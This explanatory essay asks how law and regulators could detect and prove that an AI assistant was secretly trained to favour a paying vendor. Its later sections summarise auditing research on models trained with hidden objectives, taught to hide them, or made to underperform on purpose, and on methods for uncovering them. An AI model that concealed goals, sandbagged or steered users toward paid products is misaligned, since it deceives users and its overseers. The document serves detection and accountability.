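EU law draws a similar line between personal and general advice. The second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II) defines investment advice as a personal recommendation, one that the adviser presents as suitable for a particular person or bases on that person's circumstances. A recommendation made only to the public doesn't count. A company that gives investment advice as a business generally needs authorisation.

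An authorised adviser that calls itself independent can't keep payments from fund companies, apart from minor benefits such as training events. Other advisers may accept a payment only if they disclose it in advance and it improves the quality of the service without interfering with their duty to act in the client's best interest. Training a model to favour one fund seems unlikely to improve the service, so a payment for doing so would probably be unlawful even if the adviser disclosed it.

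The European Commission proposed going further in its Retail Investment Strategy of May 2023, which would have banned commissions on sales made without advice. The Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed in December 2025 to keep commissions legal, with stricter tests.

These rules protect few people who use a general assistant whose developer is not authorised. In March 2025, the European Securities and Markets Authority warned retail investors that publicly available AI tools are not authorised or supervised as investment advisers. A regulator could argue that an assistant giving personal recommendations is providing investment advice without permission, but that objection would apply whether or not anyone had paid to influence them.

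UK financial advisers have been unable to take commission from product providers for advising retail investors since the end of 2012. Outside regulated advice, whether a company owes loyalty depends mainly on what it has undertaken to do. The leading recent case is the UK Supreme Court's *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025), about car dealers who arranged credit for their customers. The lenders paid the dealers commissions that the customers knew about only in part or not at all. The customers argued that the dealers owed them loyalty and that the commissions were bribes.

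The Court rejected this. A person owes a fiduciary's loyalty when they take on responsibility for someone else's property or affairs and should realise that the other person expects single-minded loyalty. Being able to influence a decision is not enough. The customers knew the dealer was trying to sell them a car, and the dealer never suggested it was setting its own interests aside. According to the Court's press summary, a dealer can offer to look for the best deal without promising to act altruistically.

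A car dealer obviously wants to make a sale, but nothing about an assistant suggests that it gains from recommending a particular fund. The Court also accepted that someone who has to give disinterested advice can be a fiduciary. A company that promises "independent and unbiased" answers, as OpenAI does, comes closer to taking on that role than the dealers did. But answering a question is very different from managing someone's affairs, and the Court was reluctant to find a duty of selfless loyalty in ordinary commercial dealings. The developer of a general assistant would probably not owe this duty, though a company whose assistant managed a user's savings might. If it did, the user could sue the vendor directly for bribery, because the person who pays a bribe is liable for it.

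One of the customers, Johnson, won on a different ground, the Consumer Credit Act 1974, which lets a court intervene when the relationship between a lender and a borrower is unfair. The commission on his loan was 25% of the sum he borrowed and 55% of the total charge for credit. The dealer claimed in its documents that it chose from a panel of lenders to suit his needs, but one lender had a right of first refusal. Johnson had not read the documents, but the Court doubted that a lender could expect an unsophisticated customer to do so. It ordered the lender to pay him the commission with interest. Two months later the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates UK financial firms, proposed a compensation scheme for car finance agreements made between 2007 and 2024, as RPC's *The boundaries of bribery* reports.

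Johnson's ground would not help in the fund example, because it concerns only credit. It could help a borrower if a lender paid for the training, but the case would be harder because one payment can influence many customers, so the amount per customer can look harmless. Suppose a lender pays a developer £500,000 and the assistant sends it 50,000 borrowers, who each take out a £5,000 loan. The payment comes to £10 per borrower, or 0.2% of each loan. The Court treated the high commission in Johnson's case as a powerful sign of unfairness, and said that failing to disclose a commission is not necessarily unfair by itself. A borrower would therefore have to rely mainly on the false impression that the assistant had chosen the loan to suit the borrower's needs.

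### Should every assistant owe its users loyalty?

All these rules cover only particular products, professions or relationships, so several scholars have proposed a broader duty. The law professor Jack Balkin argued in 2016 that online companies should be "information fiduciaries", because people trust them with personal information much as they trust a doctor or a lawyer. In 2020 the physicist Anthony Aguirre and three co-authors applied a similar idea to AI systems. They thought companies should design these systems to minimise conflicts of interest, reveal those that remain, and put users' interests first.

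Such a duty would cover the original running example. The developer could not accept the vendor's money without its users' informed consent, and a restaurant owner would have the same protection as a private consumer. No one would have to decide whether accounting software is an investment, or whether an answer is an advertisement, an endorsement or a search result.

The most serious objection is that a company can't be loyal to its users while its business depends on money from someone else. Lina Khan and David Pozen made this argument against Balkin's proposal in 2019. Directors owe duties to shareholders, and if the company depends on advertising, what is good for shareholders will often be bad for users. A strict duty to users would force the company to change its business, but one loose enough to permit that business might achieve very little.

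The same dilemma arises for assistants. Developers sell advertisements next to answers, promote their own products, and give paying users better models than free ones. A fiduciary would need informed consent for many of these conflicts. Judges who wanted to avoid making the whole industry unlawful would probably interpret the duty loosely, and a loose duty might also permit paid training if the terms of service mentioned "commercial partners".

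The number of users is a smaller obstacle to a duty of loyalty than it seems. The UK Supreme Court noted that a trustee can serve many people with competing interests, provided the trustee decides between them in a disinterested way. An assistant doesn't have to favour one user over another to give each of them advice that nobody has paid to influence.

A narrower duty would avoid most of the dilemma. Lawmakers could extend the EU's rule for independent financial advisers to assistants that recommend any kind of product. A company offering independent recommendations could then not keep payments meant to influence them, though it could still sell labelled advertisements beside its answers. The rule would do little about self-preferencing, and a company could escape it by no longer claiming to be independent. But the company would then have to tell users that its recommendations were for sale,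 which the developer in the running example has strong reasons to avoid.

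## How has the law handled commissions built into ranking software before?

Authorities have acted several times against ranking software that favoured its owner or companies that paid, even when users saw no advertisement. US regulators banned the practice in airline reservation systems in 1984 but now only require disclosure. An Australian court ordered the hotel comparison site Trivago to pay A$44.7 million, and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority got hotel-booking sites to promise clearer explanations. The Australian case is the most useful one for considering AI assistants, because the judgments detail how the regulator proved what the software did.

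### Airline reservation systems

From the mid-1970s, American Airlines and United Airlines installed terminals for their reservation systems, Sabre and Apollo, in travel agencies. An agent typed in a route and a date, and the system listed many airlines' flights, one screen at a time. In the early 1980s, American found that agents booked the flight on the first line more than half the time, and a flight on the first screen 92% of the time.

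American could therefore win bookings by changing the order of flights. Its formula scored flights on factors such as travel time and connections, and American adjusted each factor's weight so that its own flights ranked higher. American could also push rivals down. After New York Air began flying between New York and Detroit in 1981, its flights sank to the bottom of the screen, its bookings collapsed and it gave up the route. Some airlines, known as co-hosts, paid the systems' owners for better positions in what looked to agents like an ordinary timetable.

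The motive was easy to establish because American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress in 1983 that the airline had created the system to favour its own flights. An AI developer with a secret contract is unlikely to admit its motive.

In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, banned the reservation systems used by travel agents from ordering flights by airline identity. Its rules also let anyone request the ranking criteria, the weight given to each and the programmers' specifications, so a rival could check the formula. The ban ended the crudest manipulation, but agents still booked a disproportionate share of flights with the airline that supplied their system. Owning the system gave an airline other advantages that a neutral display did not remove, such as a close business relationship with the agency.

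By the early 2000s the US airlines had sold their stakes in the reservation systems, and travellers could compare fares online. The Department of Transportation, which had inherited the rules, decided they were no longer necessary and let them expire in 2004. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Airline Computer Reservations Systems* (2011) still lists sections headed "Prohibition against carrier bias" and "Sunset Date".

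The department later adopted a milder rule that bars airlines and ticket agents from *undisclosed* bias when they show several airlines' flights online, as the Federal Register's *Enhancing Airline Passenger Protections III* (2016) explains. Companies had to comply from February 2017, after the industry asked for more time, according to the Department of Transportation's *Limited Exception of Compliance Date for Certain Provisions*. The rule was still in force in August 2026.

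Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Airline Information Systems* (2016), a system that favours certain airlines must display a notice at the top of every set of results, stating that the flights are "not displayed in neutral order" and that some airlines get preferential treatment. The notice doesn't have to name those airlines or disclose whether anyone paid. Disclosure alone doesn't seem to permit every preference, because the flights that best match the user's search must still be at least as prominent as any others. A disclosed preference would then matter mainly among flights that match equally well, much as the accounting vendor's payment matters among equally suitable products.

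If an airline paid to fine-tune an assistant that searches for flights and sells tickets, the resulting preference for that airline would fall under the rule, which covers any factor "directly or indirectly relating to carrier identity". The company running the assistant would have to put the notice on every set of results, but would not need to know which results the payment had changed. An assistant that only chats about airlines is probably outside the rule, which applies to systems that combine airlines' schedules, fares or seat availability.

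Unlike the 1984 rules, the current rule gives outsiders no right to see the ranking criteria, so it depends heavily on companies admitting their own bias. It is hard to tell how much effect it has had.

The EU has had a code of conduct for reservation systems since 1989. The current version, a 2009 regulation, requires a neutral main display for travel agents, with flights ordered by price or by departure and travel time. It was still in force in 2025, although the European Commission was planning to revise it. The code is stricter than the US rule because it prohibits a biased main display even if the bias is disclosed.

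### How the Australian regulator proved its case against Trivago

Trivago compares prices from hotel-booking sites. For each hotel, it showed one offer in large green type and a few others beside it in smaller type. Its television advertisements promised to find people their "ideal hotel for the best price". The booking sites paid Trivago a fee for each click on their offers and set the fee by bidding. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Trivago in August 2018.

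The trial judgment, the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), describes how the software chose the green offer. The software scored each offer and picked the one with the highest score. The inputs that mattered most were the price of the room, the fee, and a "priority modifier" that adjusted the fee. Trivago said the modifier reflected the quality of the booking site's web page, but never proved this. If a booking site bid less than a minimum fee, its offer did not appear, even if it was the cheapest.

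Each side called an expert to explain how much the fee mattered. The experts had descriptions of the algorithm and Trivago's data for three days in four cities. The ACCC's expert, Victor Bajanov, did not at first have the numbers Trivago used to combine the inputs, so he reconstructed the scoring from the data. He found that price had the largest effect on an offer's score.

Bajanov then examined what separated the winning offers from the losing ones. Most offers had no realistic chance of winning, so whatever explained their low scores might have little to do with who won. He trained a machine-learning model to predict the winner and measured how much each input contributed to its predictions. The fee accounted for 53% to 59% of the total contribution, and the price for 1% or less.

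Trivago's expert, David Parkes of Harvard, used the company's actual numbers. He changed the inputs and observed how this affected the choice of green offer. By this method, price had a relative importance of 46% to 60%, and the fee 34% to 45%.

An invented example shows how both could be right. Suppose an offer's score is twice its fee minus its price, and three sites offer the same room:

| Booking site | Price | Fee per click | Score |
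|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200 | $0.50 | −199 |
| B | $201 | $2.00 | −197 |
| C | $260 | $2.00 | −256 |

Site B wins because of its fee, although A is cheaper. But B would lose if it raised its price by $5, and C was too expensive to compete. Parkes measured how sensitive the outcome was to price, while Bajanov measured what distinguished the winners once competition had pushed most prices close together.

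The judge did not choose between the methods. They answered different questions, and even on Trivago's own evidence the fee was the second most important factor. The experts also agreed on several facts:

- In 66.8% of listings, the green offer cost more than the cheapest one.
- The difference was usually small. The green offer was within 1% of the lowest price in 63.1% of listings, and within 10% in 88.7%.
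- When the green offer was not the cheapest, it carried a higher fee than the cheapest offer 95.9% of the time. The fee explained the choice better than any other factor.

The 66.8% figure did not by itself show that the fees were responsible, since a more expensive offer might include breakfast or free cancellation. Trivago argued that the fee indirectly reflected these advantages, because a site with a better offer expects more bookings and can afford to bid more. Parkes checked 85 listings and found that the green offers tended to have better features than the cheapest ones. The judge was not persuaded, because the algorithm used no information about room features and nobody had shown how booking sites decided what to bid.

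A developer could make the same argument about the accounting vendor, that only a company with a good product would pay for recommendations. The Australian case suggests that the developer would need evidence for this. A vendor might equally pay because its product was profitable, or because few people chose it without help.

Trivago appealed, complaining that Bajanov's prediction model was based only on the algorithm's results and not on the algorithm itself. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020), three judges dismissed the appeal. They saw no good reason why a court could not infer from an algorithm's results how it worked. That would help anyone trying to prove a preference in a model's weights, but the judges did not have to rely on results alone. Parkes, who had the algorithm, agreed that the fee explained the choice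 when the green offer was not the cheapest. The judges also noted that Trivago knew best how its algorithm worked but had called none of its staff to testify.

### What Trivago had told its users

The ACCC also had to prove that the website misled people. Trivago admitted that its "best price" advertising was misleading, but denied that the green offer conveyed the same message. The trial judge found that the offer's colour, size and position gave users the impression that it was either the cheapest or better in some other way. An employee had written in an internal email that changing font sizes or colours had "a significant impact on user behaviour". Over about 13 months, users clicked on a green offer in 20 million visits and opened the full list of offers in only 4.7 million.

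An assistant's recommendation could mislead people even if its developer never promised neutrality. The judge did not find that Trivago presented itself as impartial after its television advertising stopped in July 2018, but he found that the green offer continued to mislead people.

On appeal, Trivago argued that it was only giving its opinion of the best offer. The judges replied that people expect a search engine to rank results objectively and know that no human is choosing them. This reasoning might not fully apply to chatbots, because a conversational answer may feel more like an opinion than a hotel listing does. The judges also observed that users had no reason to suspect that the size of a fee had anything to do with their search, and this point does fully apply to chatbots.

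From October 2017, Trivago told users who moved the cursor over an information button that its ranking took into account the "level of compensation" from booking sites. Both courts found this inadequate because many users would never see it, "compensation" was a vague word for a fee per click, and the text did not reveal how much the fee mattered. In April 2019 Trivago added the words "How payments to us affect ranking" beside the button, but the explanation behind it was still unclear. SCL's *The Deceptive Algorithm in Court*, a legal commentary, warns that a short description of an algorithm will not convince a judge if it conflicts with how the algorithm works across many searches.

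### The penalty and its limits

In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022), the Federal Court of Australia ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million in penalties. Trivago had proposed up to A$15 million and the ACCC at least A$90 million. Of the total, A$30.6 million was for the first 17 months, when the advertising was most misleading. The judge found that Trivago had deliberately designed the algorithm to work as it did, but he did not decide what its senior managers had known.

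He used two figures as benchmarks. Trivago had earned at least A$53 million more in fees than it would have if users had clicked on the cheapest offers, and users had paid about A$30 million more for their rooms, after allowing for cancellations. But the individual losses were too small for most people to notice, let alone sue over. Users clicked about 57 million times on green offers that were not the cheapest, and if 3% of those clicks led to a booking, as Trivago's data suggest, the average loss was very roughly A$20 per booking.

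In the accounting example, users may lose nothing at all, but a court could still look at what the vendor had paid the developer.

Trivago put its profit from the misconduct at about A$1.7 million, and the penalty was many times that, enough to be a real deterrent. The money went to the government, though, and there was no evidence that Trivago had compensated anyone. The judge also issued a five-year injunction against presenting green offers as the cheapest or best when they were not. Like the FTC's order against LendEDU, the injunction restricted the company's claims but did not stop the company from using payments in its rankings.

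### Hotel-booking sites in the United Kingdom

The CMA began its own investigation in October 2017. According to the CMA's *Online hotel booking* (2017), it was concerned about hidden charges, misleading discounts, and whether the commission a hotel paid affected its place in the search results. It demanded information from companies across the industry and sent questionnaires to customers and hotels, according to CMS's *CMA secures commitments from holiday booking sites on sales practices*. In June 2018 it started enforcement action against several sites.

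In February 2019 Expedia, Booking.com, Agoda, Hotels.com, ebookers and Trivago gave the CMA formal undertakings to change their websites by September, so the CMA never had to prove its case in court. Travel Weekly's *U.K. imposes new rules for selling hotels online* reports that the companies agreed to state clearly how they ranked hotels, and that not all of them had engaged in the practices the CMA had identified. SCL's *CMA publishes principles on accommodation booking websites* reports that the CMA also published principles for the whole industry, which cover the failure to disclose how payments affect results. Another 25 companies had signed up by September 2019.

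The UK undertakings let sites keep selling influence over their rankings as long as they disclosed it. They were quick to obtain and covered much of the industry, whereas the Australian case took nearly four years and dealt with one company. But the undertakings left no public record of how any site's ranking worked, and changes to websites do not show that customers understood the new explanations. Trivago added a line about payments to its Australian site two months after giving the undertakings, and the Australian court found the explanation inadequate.

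Outside researchers had tried to work out how booking platforms ranked hotels. A study of two platforms, reported by PhocusWire, found that hotels ranked lower if they charged less on another platform or on their own website. Outsiders could not tell whether the platforms were punishing these hotels or using a formula that favoured hotels likely to produce bookings. Such a formula could have had the same effect, because people who find a room cheaper elsewhere will book it there.

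### A ranking formula compared with a trained model

Trivago's formula included the fee as an input, which anyone with access to the algorithm could find. Paid fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses for many other subjects, so there is no separate input for the fee.

This makes the baseline much harder to establish. In the invented hotel example, an expert could give all three sites the same fee and run the formula again. Site A would win, showing that the fee had changed that particular result. The accounting assistant has no fee to reset, and even comparing it with a second model trained without the paid examples would show only a difference in recommendation rates.

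| Evidence | Trivago | The accounting assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Fees for each click | A contract with the vendor |
| How payment affects results | An input in the formula | Paid examples in the training files, with no separate term in the weights |
| Results without payment | Run the formula again with equal fees | Train another model without the paid examples |
| Sign of a worse result | A cheaper offer for the same hotel | None, if the products are equally suitable |
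| Internal documents | Emails, descriptions of the algorithm | Emails, invoices, instructions for marking answers |
| Tests | Repeated searches | Repeated questions |

The lack of a price comparison may be as serious a problem for a regulator as the missing input. The ACCC could say that Trivago put a more expensive offer on top in two-thirds of listings, and everybody understood why that was wrong. A regulator that found the accounting vendor in 41% of answers would have no similar reason to call any of those answers worse.

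Having a formula is only a limited advantage, though. Two experts with access to Trivago's data still gave very different figures for the importance of price, and Bajanov's prediction model needed only the inputs and results, not the formula itself. The same approach could work on an assistant whose weights nobody can interpret, but only if payments vary. Trivago's data contained many bids of different sizes, while the accounting developer has one contract with one vendor. If the developer sold preferences to dozens of companies, an investigator could test whether those that paid more gained more recommendations.

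The closest equivalent to Trivago's fee input is an instruction used in training, which marks answers as better because they name the vendor. That instruction is as explicit as a fee in a formula, and a regulator that obtained it could read it without understanding the model's weights. But a developer can delete its training files once training is finished and the assistant will go on recommending the vendor, whereas Trivago needed its formula for every hotel search.

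## How could a regulator prove that a preference was paid for and trained in?

A regulator would probably have to prove this from the developer's own records, such as the contract with the vendor, the training files and the emails about them. It would need to show three things: that the assistant favours the vendor, that training caused this, and that payment caused the training. If the regulator has an earlier version of the assistant for comparison, it can establish the first by asking both versions enough questions. Establishing the second usually requires access to the developer's models and training data. The third is an ordinary question about a business deal, which testing a model cannot answer.

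### Does the assistant favour the vendor?

Suppose a regulator has copies of the accounting assistant from before and after the paid training. It asks each version 1,000 independent bookkeeping questions, and the vendor's share of recommendations rises from 22% to 41%. Even two identical assistants would give slightly different results, because their output is partly random, so the regulator has to check whether chance could explain the gap.

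Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to do this for language models. The regulator divides the gap by its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary if the regulator repeated the test with new questions. The result is a z-score:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the vendor's shares before and after the training, and n is the number of questions put to each version. The gap is 0.19 and its standard error is 0.0203, so z is about 9. If the training had changed nothing, only 5% of such tests would give a z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction, and almost none would give a score of 9.

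A small rise is much harder to detect. If the share went from 22% to 25%, z would be about 1.6, which chance could easily produce. This would not show that the training had no effect, because the test may simply have been too small. To have an 80% probability of detecting a real three-point rise, the regulator would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

or roughly 3,100 questions for each version.

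| Change in the vendor's share | Questions per version | z-score | 95% range for the true rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% to 41% | 1,000 independent | 9.3 | 15 to 23 points |
| 22% to 25% | 1,000 independent | 1.6 | −1 to 7 points |
| 22% to 25% | 3,100 independent | 2.8 | 1 to 5 points |
| 22% to 41% | 1,000 closely related | 3.1 | 7 to 31 points |
| 22% to 25% | 1,000 closely related | 0.5 | −8 to 14 points |

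The last two rows assume that the questions resemble each other, so each one adds less information. In Miller's example of a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one that treats every question as independent. Fifty questions about late invoices could similarly inflate the standard error of the bookkeeping test. If it tripled, the regulator would need nine times as many questions, or about 28,000 per version, to detect the three-point rise.

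By repeating one question many times, a regulator would learn a lot about how an assistant answers that question but little about its bookkeeping advice in general, because recommendations can change with the wording. In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) asked assistants with web search to recommend products such as customer-management software. When they repeated a question word for word, 50% to 61% of the brands named in either answer appeared in both. The overlap fell to 29% when they made a minor wording change, such as replacing "best" with "top", and to about 14% when they added a detail such as the size of the buyer's company.

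Jack and colleagues, who work at a marketing-technology firm, think this undermines the commercial services that track how often assistants mention a brand. A rival accounting company might well bring figures from one of these services to a regulator. The figures could justify a closer look, but a fall in the rival's share of mentions might only reflect how the service worded its questions.

The regulator also has to decide whether its claim covers only the questions it tested or the wider range of questions like them. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, makes this distinction about model performance. Two models can differ significantly on the tested questions without differing significantly on the wider range. A consumer case would normally need to show a difference on the wider range, because it concerns what ordinary users are told.

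Asking both versions the same questions makes the comparison somewhat more precise, because some questions favour the vendor under either version. If the two versions' results on each question had a correlation of 0.5, the z-score for the three-point rise would increase from 1.6 to about 2.2 under Miller's formula, without any extra questions.

Personalisation further increases the number of questions a regulator needs to ask. An assistant that remembers its users may recommend the vendor to restaurant owners and hardly ever to freelancers, and a test from new accounts with no history would miss this. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) offers regulators a method that generates questions from varied user profiles and turns the answers into comparable lists of choices. But to detect a three-point rise separately for each of ten kinds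 of user, the regulator would need about 31,000 questions per version instead of 3,100.

The assistant may also change during the test. Providers can alter the routing of questions, the safety software or the model's numerical precision without announcing a new version, as Żatuchin (2026) warns in *The Dice Roll Method*. A regulator that tested the old version in March and the new one in June could mistake such a change for an effect of the training. It would do better to test both versions on the same days, using its own copies if possible.

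If a regulator screened 100 vendors that had paid nothing, about five would cross the 1.96 threshold by chance. It should therefore treat a vendor's first result above the threshold as a lead and test that vendor again with new questions.

### Without the earlier model

All of this assumes the regulator has the earlier version. An outside researcher usually has only the current assistant, which recommends the vendor in 41% of its answers. Asking the assistant more questions would make that figure more precise, but would not reveal that the rate was 22% in the earlier version.

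A regulator could compare the assistant with other companies' assistants, as Catal and colleagues did to look for self-preferencing, but these differ in many ways besides payment. An archive of the same assistant's old answers would be a better comparison, though the developer may have changed much else between versions. Unpaid training can also produce a large shift, as it did in Parikh's models.

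Researchers can test some innocent explanations for a model's preference. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) describes one such experiment, in which AI search ranked the same web page lower under an invented brand name than under its real one, an effect the paper calls familiarity bias. If the accounting assistant preferred the vendor's product under its real name but not under an invented one, the name must have influenced the choice. But the vendor might be famous, and this experiment can't distinguish the effect of fame from that of payment.

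The regulator does not need a neutral model, only the assistant's own baseline, but it has to get that from the developer.

### Did training cause the preference?

The most direct test is to retrain the model. The developer or an independent expert would start from the version saved just before the paid stage, repeat the training without the vendor's influence, and ask both models the same questions. Fine-tuning generally costs far less than pre-training, so this could be affordable even for a large model.

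The developer might say that it was only improving the assistant's bookkeeping, and that the vendor's software happened to suit the lessons. The expert should therefore keep the bookkeeping questions in the comparison but mark the answers on quality alone, whichever product they recommend. If the assistant then recommended the vendor 26% of the time, four of the 19 points would come from the extra bookkeeping practice and the other 15 from giving higher marks to answers that recommended the vendor.

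Training involves some randomness, so the expert should repeat each run. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained some small models three times, with the data in a different order each time, and got similar measurements in almost every case. This is encouraging, though commercial models are much larger.

If the earlier model or the data no longer exists, the regulator has to look for traces of the training in the finished model. Researchers have tested how well auditors can do this by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and asking people to find it without telling them what it is.

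Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known experiment in 2025 as *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They gave a model 52 false beliefs about what automated graders reward, such as that recipes score better if they contain chocolate. The model learned to please these imaginary graders and to hide that it was doing so. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of four teams discovered the objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model.

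Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and another exercise that year went much worse. Jordan Taylor and colleagues gave auditors five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that the auditors classified only one of the five correctly. They must have misjudged at least two of the three models that were not underperforming, which is a serious warning for anyone who wants to use such an audit in court.

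Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the exercise thousands of times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained each model not to admit to its behaviour. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, which resembles a paid preference except that it favours a country. The agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right.

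With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. Its success rate rose to 58% with the best additional tool, which used a second model to write many varied passages for the suspect model to continue. Tools for reading the suspect model's internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall than the best tools that used only its output. Average success ranged from 22% to 51% depending on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger model might do better.

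A regulator investigating the accounting vendor would have an easier job than the agent in one respect. A complaint would already name the vendor and the product, so the regulator could go straight to questions about bookkeeping, while the agent had to search for a behaviour that might concern anything. But a list of ten guesses that includes the right answer is very poor evidence, even if it provides a good lead. The regulator would have to settle on one explanation and rule out the others.

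### Comparing the model with its earlier self

Auditors find a planted preference much more often when they have the original model. In its experiment with the preference for Fanta, *Distill to Detect* ran two AI auditing tools 30 times each on the altered model. One identified the preference in 33% of its sessions and the other in 17%. The researchers then trained a small add-on for the original model to imitate the altered one. The add-on was too small to copy every difference, so it mostly picked up the strongest one, which was the preference. The resulting copy exaggerated the preference, and the two tools identified it in 100% and 67% of their sessions.

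Kocher and colleagues use a simpler comparison. They give both models the same ordinary web text and record the score that each assigns to every possible next word. The difference for a word v after a passage x is

Δ(v, x) = score after training − score before training

At each of 30 points in each of 1,000 passages, they list the 100 words whose scores rose most, then count how many of the 30,000 lists each word appears on. When they tried this on an open copy of Marks and colleagues' model, "chocolate" came near the top, and the leading words pointed to at least a third of the 52 planted beliefs.

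If the accounting vendor's name ranked high on such a list, in text unrelated to bookkeeping, the regulator would have strong evidence that the training had increased the model's tendency to mention the vendor. The regulator would still need to ask the model bookkeeping questions to measure the effect on its recommendations. The name's absence would prove little, because the method missed up to two-thirds of the planted beliefs.

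A regulator could also compare the models' answers, but subtle changes can get lost among larger ones. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), two methods of comparing answers found undocumented differences between a preview of Google's Gemini and its stable release. Neither detected that another model had learned to assume its user was a woman. Instead, they picked up a side effect of the training, which was that the model's answers had become shorter and less detailed. A regulator that asked only what had changed could miss the accounting preference in the same way, but one that asked specifically about the vendor would be less likely to.

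The running example suits all these methods because the paid training was a separate stage with a definite starting point. Szablewski and colleagues point out that many leading models have no natural earlier version to compare with. If a developer had mixed the vendor's examples into years of other training, it might have no copy of the model that differed only in lacking those examples.

### What can tools that read the weights show?

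A regulator can use interpretability tools to examine a model's internal activity for evidence of what it has learned. One kind, the sparse autoencoder, breaks this activity down into many separate features, some of which correspond to recognisable subjects. Even if a regulator found a feature for the vendor's software and saw it influence a recommendation, the feature could have come from pre-training, since that data would have mentioned the vendor anyway.

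*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this research, describes a way to identify features that come from fine-tuning. Researchers first train the autoencoder on the original model. They then adapt it in stages to the new data alone, the fine-tuned model alone, and both together. A feature that appears only with both probably comes from the fine-tuning. This would link the feature to a stage of training, but not to any payment.

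The same tool can give very different results for the same preference. Szablewski and colleagues built 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The tools' success still varied greatly with the training method, the data and the underlying model, and a tool that worked well on one quirk often did poorly on another. A court should therefore be wary if an expert reports that a tool found nothing, because the tool may not work on models trained that way.

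Some of the test models may also represent real ones poorly. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that training a model to have a single quirk can damage its general abilities. Across 19 models, one common tool worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. A regulator might therefore have more success using the tool on a commercial assistant, because its developer would want it to stay capable.

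*Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether success with planted behaviours carries over to behaviours that arise naturally. This is a serious limitation for most AI safety research, but it matters less for paid preferences because a developer that trains one in for a vendor is also planting a behaviour on purpose.

### Searching the training data

The paid pairs of answers may be the most persuasive technical evidence, because anyone can read them. If the regulator obtains the files, it can search them for the vendor's name and count how often an answer that mentions the vendor was marked as better.

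Parikh's search of public training data found hardly any examples of the recommended brands, but it covered only requests that mentioned a product category and a word such as "recommend" or "best". Parikh warns that indirect associations elsewhere in the data could still have caused the models' choices. Neither an empty search nor a few hundred mentions of a well-known vendor is enough to show whether a developer trained in a paid preference. The regulator should check whether answers that name the vendor win more often than equally good answers that name a rival.

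Even the stage of training that produced a preference can be hard to identify. Parikh found that OLMo 3 7B's brand choices shifted during preference training when measured by the probability of each brand, but during the next stage, reinforcement learning, when the model answered freely. A developer could use a discrepancy like this to argue that the vendor's examples came too early or too late to have caused the preference.

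Data attribution methods go further and estimate which training examples most influenced a given answer. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) adjusts a model slightly towards an answer and slightly away from it, then finds the training examples that the two adjusted models handle most differently. The results agreed well with checks that retrained models from scratch. But other methods can rank the examples differently, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. The two experts in the Trivago case got very different figures from the same algorithm even though both were acting honestly. A court could reduce the problem by making the two sides agree on a method before anyone sees the results.

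### Why advertising detectors are a poor fit

*Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) describes software trained to spot advertising in an assistant's answers. The researchers used 44,727 answers from Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity and two other AI search services. Other models had inserted an advertisement into 13,996 of them. The detectors learned to tell which answers contained an advertisement, and the best could mark exactly where it was.

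Heineking and colleagues then made nine new sets of test answers by changing the instructions for writing the advertisements, the model that wrote them, or both. The larger detectors remained mostly reliable, but the lightweight ones, which could run on a user's own phone or laptop, became much less reliable.

These detectors look for signs that someone has added promotional text to an answer, but the accounting assistant's answers contain no added text. After the training, it might recommend the vendor in the same words as before, only more often, and no detector could tell two identical answers apart. A detector that flagged every recommendation of the vendor would only count recommendations, which the regulator can do without it. Qiu and Mei make a related point that the success of earlier detectors was in finding inserted advertisements, not subtler influences such as framing.

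The detectors could still help detect a hidden instruction in the system prompt, since it may produce recognisably promotional sentences. A regulator that does not yet know how a preference arose might run a detector as a quick first check.

### Did payment cause the training?

Evidence about the payment has to come from people and documents. The accounting vendor presumably wants to know that it got what it paid for, so the developer has probably measured the recommendation rate before and after the training and sent the vendor the results. Those results could prove nearly the whole case, including the baseline rate, which is hard for outsiders to establish.

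| Evidence | What it could show | What it might leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | What the vendor bought | Whether the developer delivered it |
| Invoices and bank records | Who paid, how much and when | What the payment was for |
| Instructions for marking answers | That naming the vendor counted as better | Why the developer wrote them |
| Training logs | Which data the developer used, when, and who approved the run | Whether anyone outside the company asked for it |
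| Emails and messages | The reason for the training | Often little, if they are frank |
| Reports to the vendor | The vendor's share before and after | Whether other changes contributed |
| An employee's account | How the documents fit together | Whether a court will believe it |

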